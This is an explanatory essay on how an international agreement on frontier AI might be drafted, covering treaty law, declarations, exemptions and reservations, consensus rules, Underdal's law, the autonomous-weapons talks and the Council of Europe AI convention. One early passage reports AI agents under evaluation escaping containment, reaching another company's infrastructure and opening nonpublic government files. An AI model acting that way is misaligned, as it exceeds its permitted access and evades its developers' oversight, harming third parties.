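# International agreements on frontier AI: consensus drafting, minimum measures and exemptions

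## What an agreement on frontier AI would bind states to do

An international agreement on frontier AI would be a treaty in which states promise one another to limit or supervise the most capable AI systems. No such treaty exists as of December 2026, though governments discussed the idea in several places during the autumn. States join treaties more readily when they can exempt their security services, for example, or decline measures their constitutions forbid, but these exemptions weaken the commitments that make a treaty worth having.

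Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the training that produces them. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) used the word "frontier" in nearly this sense, for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, but it also included some narrow systems with dangerous capabilities. A system at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it now, so a treaty cannot simply list systems by name. The usual substitute is a threshold of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

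### Training and deployment

A treaty can impose duties when a developer trains a model or when it deploys one. In training, the developer runs huge amounts of data through the model on thousands of specialised chips and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. The developer later deploys the model by opening it to customers or publishing the weights for anyone to copy.

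The case for a duty at deployment is that release exposes the public to risk. In a paper summarised in Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University argues that releasing a sufficiently capable model changes the threat before anyone has committed an offence with it. Release can also be irreversible, since nobody can recall weights that have left the developer's control.

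An AI system can do damage before release. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Another OpenAI agent opened nonpublic files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and systems that Anthropic was evaluating reached outside computers after a configuration error gave them internet access. Biometric Update points out that all of this happened in testing, before any customer had the systems. A treaty whose duties began at release would not have covered these cases. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wants licences to be required both before development and before release, as its president set out in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). Treaty drafters also have a practical reason to regulate training. A very large training run needs many chips and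 a lot of electricity, which outsiders can look for, whereas copying finished weights takes almost no resources.

A state could impose such duties on its own developers without a treaty. It may hesitate because its companies would slow down while foreign companies might not, and a dangerous system built abroad could still do harm at home. After his September summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports his reason, which was that the United States led China by at least a year and meant to keep the lead. A country that is behind also has reasons not to slow down. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, described China as determined not to miss a technological revolution a second time, though he admitted that he was projecting.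 In The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, he concludes that it is too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the two powers and the money at stake for companies.

A treaty addresses one reason states hesitate to limit frontier AI, the fear of being the only one to hold back, because each party accepts limits on condition that the others do too. It does less for a state that believes it is ahead, which may see equal limits as giving up its lead.

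### How a promise between states becomes law

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 contains most of the rules on making and keeping treaties. China is a party to it. The United States has signed but not ratified it. It does accept many of the convention's rules as customary law, which arises from states' general practice and binds them without a treaty.

A treaty might, for example, require each party to report every training run above a threshold. Delegates would negotiate the wording, the threshold, and who receives the reports. Adopting the treaty would then fix its text without obliging any state to report. Under most multilateral treaties, signing does not create that duty either, although Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires a signatory to refrain in the meantime from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state consents to be bound by ratifying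 the treaty, a formal act toward the other states that usually follows domestic approval. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must agree first.

A state becomes a party to a treaty, and is bound by it, only once it has consented and the treaty is in force for it. A treaty enters into force when it meets its own condition, commonly a certain number of ratifications. The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but it is still not in force because 44 named states must ratify it and several have not.

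The last step is domestic implementation, which may be the hardest for frontier AI. The treaty binds the state, but companies hold the information about training runs, so someone in government needs the legal power to demand it. Without that power, a government that ratified in good faith could have nothing to report. In Britain, a treaty has no direct effect in the courts until Parliament legislates. Some other constitutions make a ratified treaty part of domestic law immediately, but a statute would probably be necessary there too if the treaty only required reporting, without specifying an authority, a deadline or a penalty.

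Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty in force binding on its parties and requires them to perform it in good faith, a rule known as *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"). If a party let its developers split one large run into ten pieces, each just under the threshold, it could claim that it had reported everything the text required. The other parties could then invoke the good-faith requirement in Article 26.

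Article 27 bars a party from invoking its internal law to justify a failure to perform. Suppose a developer sues, and the country's highest court holds that compulsory reports violate a constitutional right to property. The government has to obey its court, but it is still in breach toward the other parties. They may demand performance or, if the breach is grave enough, suspend the treaty in their relations with it. Article 46 makes a narrow exception for a state whose consent manifestly violated a fundamental domestic rule on the power to conclude treaties. The exception concerns who had authority to commit the state, so it does not help a government that had the authority and later found the duty inconvenient or unconstitutional.

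Neither article creates a body to enforce it, and a determined state can break a treaty and accept the consequences. Still, Article 27 explains much of why treaties contain exemptions. A government cannot use a conflict with its constitution to excuse breaking a treaty it has joined, so if it foresees one, it has to change its law before joining, obtain an exemption, or stay out.

### Declarations

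A political declaration skips nearly all of these steps. The most important example for frontier AI is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September. It makes three requests. Companies should develop safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" to set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

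The declaration uses the word "mandatory" in a request to companies, but nothing in the text makes the testing compulsory for them. The Straits Times reported the declaration as a call for binding government oversight, but the text asks states to explore an institution and leaves open what its decisions would bind anyone to do. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) correctly reports that the declaration creates no agency, technical threshold or testing regime, so a leader who signed it and then did nothing would face embarrassment at most.

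In exchange, declarations are quick and open to actors that could not join an ordinary treaty between states. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* counts six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, as signatories of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a French initiative of November 2026. The companies undertook to permit some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut systems down when things go wrong. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he had nothing against the contents but that they would never work without regulators to follow up. He bases this on the record of the industry's voluntary standards, which is stronger evidence against the companies' promises than against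 the governments'. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the signatories of a separate accord between the White House and AI developers, which also creates no duty toward another state.

Under the Vienna Convention, an agreement can be a treaty whatever its title, provided that the states concluded it in writing and meant it to have force under international law. Spoken agreements fall outside the Convention but can still bind states. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, recently said on television that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but that no written statement from the talks contains this. The reported agreement is hard to classify because it is unclear whether the two leaders intended a legal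 commitment, and a remark by one side's minister would be weak evidence that they did.

### Six missing reports

Suppose the hypothetical reporting treaty is in force, and six parties each complete a training run above the threshold without reporting it. One is in breach, and the other five have lawful grounds for not reporting. These grounds differ in who may use them, how long they last, and how much the other parties learn.

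The first of the five relies on an exception. The treaty states that the duty to report does not cover certain runs, such as those for national defence. Every party may use the exception at any time while the treaty is in force. Because no duty to report such a run ever arises, the state has nothing to suspend, and it need not inform anyone unless the clause separately requires notice.

Another state made a reservation when it joined, declaring that it would report the runs of private companies but not those of its government laboratories. A reservation is one state's own statement, which the other parties can read from the start and object to. Where it takes effect, they may apply the same limit in their dealings with the reserving state. Article 19 of the Vienna Convention rules out any reservation that the treaty prohibits or that is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. A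 refusal to report anything would surely fail that test in a treaty about reporting.

Derogation comes from human rights law. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a party depart from certain duties during an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The party may go only as far as the situation strictly requires, and it must tell the other parties which provisions it has set aside and why. A similar clause in the AI treaty might let a country under armed attack withhold reports that would reveal where its data centres are, until the emergency ends.

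An escape clause also suspends a duty for a time, but its conditions can be much more ordinary. The familiar model is Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which lets a country suspend a trade concession when a surge of imports seriously injures its producers. An AI version might let a party stop reporting for six months if earlier reports had leaked to a rival developer, provided it notifies the other parties and accepts a review. Strictly, a derogation is an escape clause whose condition is a national emergency, but some lawyers use the word for almost any permitted departure, so the conditions in a draft are a better guide than the name.

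The last of the five has withdrawn. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permits this on three months' notice if the state explains what extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Withdrawal ends all the state's duties under the treaty, including reporting, and what the remaining parties owed it in return. A report that fell due before the withdrawal took effect is still due. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal, on twelve months' notice, only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it.

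A state's silence looks the same from outside in all six cases, but the other parties have known about a reservation since the state joined, and they receive notice of a derogation, suspension or withdrawal. An exception can leave them unaware that a run took place at all, in which case they cannot tell a state that relies on the exception from one that is cheating.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

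The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a binding treaty that states can already join, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no limit on frontier training. Governments are still arguing about whether and where to negotiate an agreement on frontier AI.

US and Chinese trade teams, led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, met between 20 and 23 September, set up an AI dialogue and held its first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The summit in Washington that week confirmed the dialogue, called for another round by the end of November, and added a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) agree on these points, but neither explains what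 an incident is. The Tribune's opinion article *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) contrasts the channel with the Cold War hotline of 1963, which worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like. For the AI channel, it is unclear what would justify a call, and the two governments have yet to agree on what each must report.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to keep AI always under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A day later, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details on what the guardrails would contain, how they would apply or when negotiations would start, but described the announcement as a new move from a president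 who had insisted that regulation would help China win. The American position can therefore shift, at least toward a bilateral arrangement.

China and the United States disagree about the forum for a multilateral agreement, even before discussing its text. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, asked whether the bilateral dialogue would be enough for global governance, answered that the UN should be the main channel. A few days earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports his speech alongside the declaration led by Finland and Norway.

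The declaration's first signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Hindustan Times notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them, and The Tribune adds India, Japan and South Korea. France later led the Paris Call, which Japan also endorsed, according to Global News. The American and Chinese governments signed neither text, although both had signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023.

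Singapore has gone further than its fellow signatories. In the General Assembly on 26 September, Balakrishnan raised the idea of a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. A framework convention is a treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions, usually leaving precise duties to later agreements; the UN's climate convention is the best-known example. States can join one before they agree on any threshold, so it is easier to conclude but may require very little at first. Balakrishnan wants testing before deployment, limits on what autonomous systems may do, and perhaps a body that borrows functions from the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies compliance with nuclear commitments. In CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, he said it was too early to conclude that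 a convention was necessary, but "at least the discussions have begun".

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI, neither of which can impose duties on states. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and in September it warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling" after the Hugging Face incident. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments. It next meets in May 2027, and an informal plenary of the General Assembly on 15 December is to build support for it. The Security Council, which heard from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face on 23 September, can impose duties on states, but the United States and China each hold a veto there.

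Governments also differ over what they fear. The UN has discussed AI since 2013, when a human rights expert raised the question of autonomous weapons, and richer and poorer countries still see the risks very differently, according to Goldberg's introduction to an interview in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*. Governments disagree even on procedure. On 25 November, a General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. The United States and the European Union had raised objections (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). Two months earlier, the president of the European Commission had signed the call for UN members to explore a new institution.

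## Consensus as a rule for drafting treaties

The General Assembly committee could approve its AI resolution on 25 November despite 57 votes against, because it decides by majority. Treaty conferences seldom vote. They prefer to adopt texts by consensus, which the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines as "the absence of any formal objection". *Multilateral Environmental Agreements Negotiator’s Handbook* (Kulovesi, Recio and colleagues, 2024) explains that when agreement seems close, the chair asks whether there is consensus and, if nobody objects, announces the decision. A delegation that wants to block the decision has to raise its nameplate, state clearly that it objects, and repeat the objection if the chair goes ahead anyway.

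Unanimity is stricter than consensus because every state has to say yes. Under consensus, a government can criticize a text and still let it through. Japan did this in 2010, when the parties to the International Criminal Court's statute met in Kampala to settle amendments on the crime of aggression. Its delegate set out Japan's problems with the text and then declined to block it, according to DIPublico's *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?* A government risks little by letting a text pass, because it can still choose never to ratify it.

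Consensus also differs from general agreement in substance, where nearly everyone is content and a few are not. Delegates fought over this at the final conference on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, after Syria, Iran and North Korea objected to the text. Mexico argued that the UN had no established definition of consensus and that the support of an overwhelming majority was enough. Russia called that a manipulation, and the president ruled that one state could block. Three years earlier, Mexico's foreign minister had chaired the climate conference in Cancún and declared consensus over Bolivia's express objection, to loud applause. Some chairs bring down the gavel before anyone can speak, as Angela Merkel did in Berlin in 1995 while oil-exporting states waved for the floor. DIPublico regards this as an abuse of office, and it is hard to disagree, since a chair who avoids hearing an objection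 presumably knows that there is one. The working rule seems to be that one objection blocks a text unless the chair feels able to ignore it, which is easier when the objection comes from a weaker state such as Bolivia than from a powerful one such as Russia.

Consensus has become the normal way for international bodies to make decisions. In *What Consensus?* (2016), Gould coded the decision rules of 219 international organisations and found that the use of consensus had increased widely and abruptly. In a database of environmental regimes cited by Hovi and Sprinz in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, unanimity or consensus makes up 47% of the formal decision rules but 79% of the rules that parties follow in practice. Although consensus now seems to protect small states, it spread partly because decolonisation left richer countries in a minority in many international bodies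 and they then pushed for it, as *Decision & Democracy at the WTO* (2021) recounts.

### From the chair's text to adoption

The model case is the Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, which ran from 1973 to 1982. Two earlier conferences had failed to agree on how far a country's territorial sea extends. The third had to settle that along with fishing, navigation, seabed mining and many other issues, and it began with many competing proposals and no draft treaty. According to the United Nations (2014), the delegates chose consensus because they doubted that majority votes could produce a lasting legal regime on matters so important to states.

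Delegations needed a common text to work on, so in 1975 the conference asked the chairmen of its three main committees to write one each, and its president added a part on settling disputes. They had no instructions on substance and could choose among the proposals or write something new. Buzan (1981) explains in *Negotiating by Consensus* that such a single negotiating text has one draft article on each issue instead of rival versions. It commits no state to anything, but it draws delegations away from their opening positions and is likely to shape the result. The conference later agreed that its officers would revise the text only if a change had widespread and substantial support, so a delegation that wanted to remove a sentence had to persuade most of the others.

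Delegates put square brackets around words they have not accepted. A 1998 draft of the biosafety protocol, a treaty on trade in genetically modified organisms, had "[import][export][may][shall]" in a sentence about giving notice of shipments. The negotiators had not yet decided whether the importing or exporting country would give notice, or whether notice would be mandatory. A draft AI treaty might contain the line "Each party [shall][should] report [all][civilian] training runs". If the delegates kept "civilian", they would exempt every military run without writing an article headed "exemptions".

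Negotiators often resolve bracketed text through a package deal, which links several issues so that a state that loses on one gains on another. Nothing is final until everything is agreed. At the law of the sea conference, coastal states obtained rights over resources out to 200 nautical miles, and naval powers kept passage through straits. The convention protects this bargain by forbidding reservations and exceptions that its own articles do not expressly permit. Kulovesi and colleagues advise delegations to leave a chair's package alone unless important national interests are at stake. This is sensible advice for finishing a treaty, but it also protects any exemption in the package, because removing it would reopen the other trades.

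When negotiators cannot agree on a trade, they may choose wording that each side can interpret in its own way. One of Buzan's examples is the 1958 convention on the continental shelf, which placed the shelf's outer edge at a depth of 200 metres or as far out as exploitation was possible, so the legal boundary moved whenever drilling technology improved. An AI treaty that covered "the most advanced models" without a measurable threshold would have a similar defect. Kulovesi and colleagues note that "constructive ambiguity" tends to appear in the last hours of a negotiation and advise avoiding it where possible. The parties may have agreed only on the words, and a compliance committee may later have to choose a meaning that none of them expected.

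The law of the sea conference departed from pure consensus at the last stage, adoption. Under a "gentleman's agreement" attached to its rules, delegates could not vote on substance until a two-thirds majority had determined that every effort at consensus had failed. They did so in April 1982. The United States then asked for a recorded vote and voted against the convention, which passed by 130 to 4, with 17 abstentions.

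### Underdal's law

In a 1980 book on fisheries in the north-east Atlantic, the political scientist Arild Underdal gave the best-known argument that agreements drafted by consensus will be weak. Hovi and Sprinz reconstruct his "law of the least ambitious programme" from three premises: an international measure needs the consent of every state it would apply to, governments judge proposals by their expected consequences, and each government counts only the consequences for itself.

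Suppose that delegates make a proposal stricter one step at a time. At each step, every government compares the treaty with having no treaty, and eventually one finds that it would be better off without one and objects. The others may have much to gain from going further, but by the third premise their gains do not change its decision, and by the first they cannot proceed without its agreement. In Underdal's words, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party".

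Underdal attached the condition that the parties consider the measure only on its own merits. Package deals and payments get around that condition, and he accepted that they sometimes work. Hovi and Sprinz give the example of a European directive on large power plants in the 1980s. Britain was the least willing member, but it gave in after the other governments compensated its former allies and left it isolated. In 1998 Underdal narrowed the veto to pivotal parties, those an agreement cannot do without. Even a superpower is not always pivotal, since the Kyoto Protocol on climate change entered into force after the United States had repudiated it.

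Hovi and Sprinz also point out that once a common rule exists, failure to agree usually leaves it in place, rather than letting each state go its own way as Underdal supposed. The party that most favours the rule can then veto any change. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, any permanent member of the Security Council could have blocked economic sanctions, but once they were in force, any permanent member could block their removal. If changing an AI treaty took consensus, a strict reporting threshold or a loose exemption could survive for as long as one party defended it.

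The order in which texts are considered can determine which one is adopted. For example, one state may want a strict text and another a mild one, while both prefer either text to none. If the strict text comes up first, the state that wants the mild one rejects it, because it knows the other will accept the mild text rather than have none. If the mild text comes up first, the strict one is adopted for the same reason. This reasoning does not hold if either state can credibly threaten to walk out, which a government with a large AI industry probably can.

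### Five states and one number

An invented example shows how exemptions affect Underdal's result. Five states, A to E, negotiate over how strictly to supervise frontier training, on a scale from 0 to 10. The strictest level each will accept is 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9 respectively.

| Text | A | B | C | D | E | Total | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same duty for all, level 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
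| Level 8, with exemptions | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 28 | 2 |
| Level 6, A and B stay out | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 0 |

If all five states must agree to the same duty, the text settles at level 2, as Underdal would predict, and the total is 10. The drafters could instead write a text at level 8 with exemptions that let each state do only what it accepts. All five could still join, and the total would rise to 28. The drafters could also let the two most reluctant states leave and set the level at 6 for the other three, which gives a total of 18 if the states outside do nothing. The text with exemptions gives by far the highest total, but State A does exactly as much under it as under the weak uniform text.

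The figure of 28 is probably too high, because the example treats each state's limit as fixed. A government may accept 8 only if its rivals accept something close to it. If D sees that A has bound itself to 2, D may also claim a constitutional difficulty. Exemptions also give negotiators a reason to understate what they could accept. C loses nothing by claiming that its limit is 3 if the drafters will write an exemption to fit.

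### When the minimum is what counts

Whether 28 is much better than 10 depends on how the states' efforts combine. In a weakest-link problem, everyone's safety depends on the least careful actor, not on the total effort. The economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced the idea in 1983 and illustrated it with an island where each inhabitant builds a stretch of the sea wall and the water comes in at the lowest point. Safety equals min(*a*₁, …, *a*₅), where each *a* is one state's effort. Both texts that include all five states then give a safety of 2, but the one with exemptions takes 18 more units of effort.

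The extra effort would not last, either. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) calculates that the best reply in such a game is to match the lowest effort among the other players, so if A stays at 2, the other four do best at 2 as well. But if the others hold at 4 or above, A's best reply is 4, because its own safety doubles. A state that stays at 2 must therefore find the effort unusually expensive, doubt the danger, or distrust the others. A treaty can address the cost by paying for supervision, and the distrust by verifying it.

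Some AI risks fit this model fairly well. If one developer loses control of a system that can spread across networks, precautions in other countries may not help much. In the Hugging Face incident, a containment failure at one firm led to an intrusion at another. Theft of model weights is similar, since a thief needs to breach only the least secure laboratory.

But a pure weakest link is an extreme assumption. Suppose instead that accidents are independent and that a state's training runs carry a yearly chance of a serious accident of 10% at level 2, 5% at level 4, 2.5% at level 6 and 1% at level 8. These figures are invented, as nobody has measured the real ones. The yearly chance of at least one accident among the five states is then about 41% under the uniform text and about 18% under the text with exemptions. It cannot fall below 10% while A stays at level 2.

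Other kinds of safety depend even less on the minimum. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) models AI safety as a problem in which a critical share of the group has to cooperate to avoid harm. If three of five states at level 6 were enough, the text with exemptions would succeed and the uniform text at level 2 would fail. A single country can supply safety research, since others can copy what it publishes. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) use the term "privileged group" for states with the means and motive to supply such a good whatever others do. They also warn that great powers acting alone may speed up the race between them.

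The effect of a low standard also depends on which state holds it. If A has no advanced chips and no developers, its low standard harms nobody for now, and the minimum that matters is the lowest among states that can train frontier models. This is close to Underdal's later point about pivotal parties. An exemption that only Luxembourg will ever use is a small concession in return for a signature, but the same exemption could cover a large part of the world's frontier training if the United States or China used it.

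### Two ways round a veto

When one objector has blocked a text under a consensus rule, other states have sometimes taken it to a body that decides by vote. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus, negotiated the nuclear test-ban treaty from 1994 to 1996. India blocked it at the end because it wanted a timetable for nuclear disarmament and objected to a rule that the treaty could not enter into force without India's ratification. Australia then took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty also went to the General Assembly in 2013, a few days after the conference negotiating that treaty had failed to reach consensus, and the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

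The vote allowed the text to be adopted despite India's objection, but it could not make India join. India has never signed, and the treaty is still not in force. Even so, only India, Pakistan and North Korea carried out declared nuclear test explosions in the 25 years after the vote. It is uncertain how much the treaty contributed to that restraint, since the main nuclear powers had their own reasons to stop testing.

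Opponents of landmines left the consensus forum earlier, before they had a draft treaty. In May 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons tightened its rules on mines but kept the weapons legal. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months and sign a complete ban. States that wanted a ban wrote it themselves, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote. When the United States asked for an exception for its mines in Korea, the others refused, and the United States withdrew. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty, which permits no reservations.

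The German magazine Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* judged in 2021 that this approach, in which willing states go first and then press the rest, had largely worked for mines. But the United States, Russia, China and India never joined, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia. The approach also suits mines better than frontier AI. A country that clears its fields protects its own farmers whatever other countries do, so each new party adds something. A ban on dangerous training runs would add very little if the states that joined were not planning any.

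### The talks on autonomous weapons

The forum that the landmine campaigners left is now the main one for discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving the strike once they are activated. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that these discussions began more than a decade ago. The convention has 128 parties, and any one of them can block a decision.

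In 2023 the parties told an expert group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to CCW (2025), an official paper for their annual meeting. The group's chair circulated a draft in December 2025. According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, he planned to skip the general debate the following March and start with the draft, and he urged delegations not to bring new ideas. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, counted over 40 states ready to negotiate on the basis of his draft at the start of that week of talks in March and over 70 by the end. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign for a ban, found that 66 of them were parties to the convention. A United Nations transcript confirms that the expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The group agreed on elements of a possible instrument but did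 not decide whether the instrument would be binding.

That question went to the convention's review conference, which ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026. Brazil and six other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon and that opponents included the United States, Russia and Israel. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the new mandate, so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status.

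Underdal's law fits this result fairly well, since around 100 states gave way to a few on the point that mattered most to them. The fit is imperfect because the opponents could also have refused to move from a mandate to list an instrument's elements to a mandate to develop one. They may have accepted the new mandate because its wording leaves both sides free to expect what they want. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a General Assembly committee resolution in October in which 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument. There therefore seems to be a large enough majority to leave the consensus forum, if its members are willing to go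 on without the countries that build the most advanced weapons.

### What a vote can lose

DIPublico argues that without consensus, negotiators would make less effort to meet objections because they would know they could override them, and that some treaties would have come out differently. A rule that let a treaty pass despite a few objections, without fixing how many, would also invite unequal treatment of states. At the arms trade conference, three smaller states objected, but it was only after Russia spoke that the president announced that a single state could block consensus.

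The law of the sea convention is good evidence for defenders of consensus because it was adopted by vote. The United States and several other industrial countries, whose companies were the most likely to mine the deep seabed, disliked its rules on that mining, but the majority kept them. Twelve years later, states had to rewrite those rules in a further agreement, which Kikugawa (2009) credits with helping the convention gain support. Germany and Britain, which had abstained in 1982, then joined, but the United States still has not. The convention had 166 parties by November 2014, so the vote hardly ruined it, but the losing side eventually got much of what it wanted on the seabed.

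The lesson applies strongly to frontier AI, since a handful of states are home to nearly all the developers. A conference could outvote the United States or China on a limit for training runs, but the outvoted state could refuse to ratify, and most of the runs would then take place outside the treaty. Voting therefore removes the veto only of states the treaty can do without. The benefit of consensus for small countries is less clear than its defenders suggest. *Decision & Democracy at the WTO* describes a practice in which the powerful members strike a bargain in a small meeting and then press the weaker ones to accept it. Each weaker member has the right to object, but few can risk doing so alone.

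Allowing a vote when consensus fails, as the law of the sea negotiations did, is a reasonable compromise. States try for consensus as long as they can, and a lone objector has a reason to bargain because the others may eventually vote. Kulovesi and colleagues observe that voting rules can influence how consensus develops even though votes are very rare. But such a rule is hard to adopt. Under most environmental treaties, the parties must adopt their rules of procedure by consensus, so a government that expects to be outvoted can block the voting rule itself. The parties to the UN climate convention have never agreed on a voting rule and have taken their decisions by consensus instead.

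## How exemptions entered the Council of Europe's AI convention

A government can influence a treaty without having a vote on it if the other negotiators want its signature enough. This happened with the first binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. The United States, Canada and Japan are only non-voting observers there, but according to CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption*, they pressed to keep private companies out of the treaty during the last round of talks in March 2024, with Britain's support. The final text covers companies but lets each government decide how much it affects them.

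The Council of Europe started exploring a treaty in 2019, and its experts suggested a framework convention. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, gives their reasons: detailed rules might be premature, rigid ones might hold back innovation, and states would be more willing to commit. A committee on AI then negotiated the text in ten meetings between April 2022 and March 2024. Eleven states from outside the organisation took part, as did the EU and 68 representatives of civil society and industry. These representatives could not join the drafting group, which settled the treaty's scope and was open only to potential parties. The secretariat told Stoyanova that the positions of individual states are not public. The published drafts show when a clause changed, but evidence of who wanted the change comes mostly from press reports and attendees.

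### From the zero draft to Article 3

Article 3 of the final text defines the convention's scope and contains its main exemptions. None of them kept its original wording.

| | Zero draft, June 2022 | Working draft, July 2023 | Bracketed draft, December 2023 | Final text, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Inside the treaty, with some extra duties for public bodies only | No mention of who carries out the activity | Three options, from full coverage to "appropriate steps" | Duty to "address" risks by a method each party declares |
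| National security | Possible ground for restricting some procedural rights | Possible ground for restricting the principles, within existing law | Four options | No duty to apply the convention |
| National defence | Outside the treaty | Same treatment as national security | Proposal to put it outside | Outside the treaty |
| Research | Inside the treaty | Outside, unless testing or use could interfere with rights | Several competing proposals | Outside until release, unless testing could interfere with rights |
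| Reservations | None | None, in brackets | None, in brackets, with a federal clause still to come | Federal clause only |

The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a proposal by the committee's chair, applied to AI activities "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors", though it set some additional requirements for the public sector alone. A revised draft of January 2023 kept this rule, as *Council of Europe Draft Convention on AI* records. That June, a Euractiv article, *EU's AI ambitions at risk*, described an American proposal to cover only AI systems used by a state or on its behalf. Each government could then opt in for its companies by a public declaration. Treaties more commonly apply in full unless a state opts out, and the article suggests that an opt-in would spare a government the embarrassment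 of opting out.

A month later, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) no longer contained the phrase about public and private actors. Stoyanova concludes that direct regulation of companies ended with this draft. The change may have been less drastic, because the new wording covered AI activities in general without specifying who carried them out. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic politician who followed the talks for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, later supported nearly identical wording because it did not exclude companies (Ævarsdóttir, *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

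The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published in December reflected the disagreement by offering three versions of the scope. Option A used the general wording. Option B applied the convention to public authorities and those acting for them, and asked parties only to take "appropriate steps" regarding companies. Option C kept the general scope but let parties address risks from companies "progressively".

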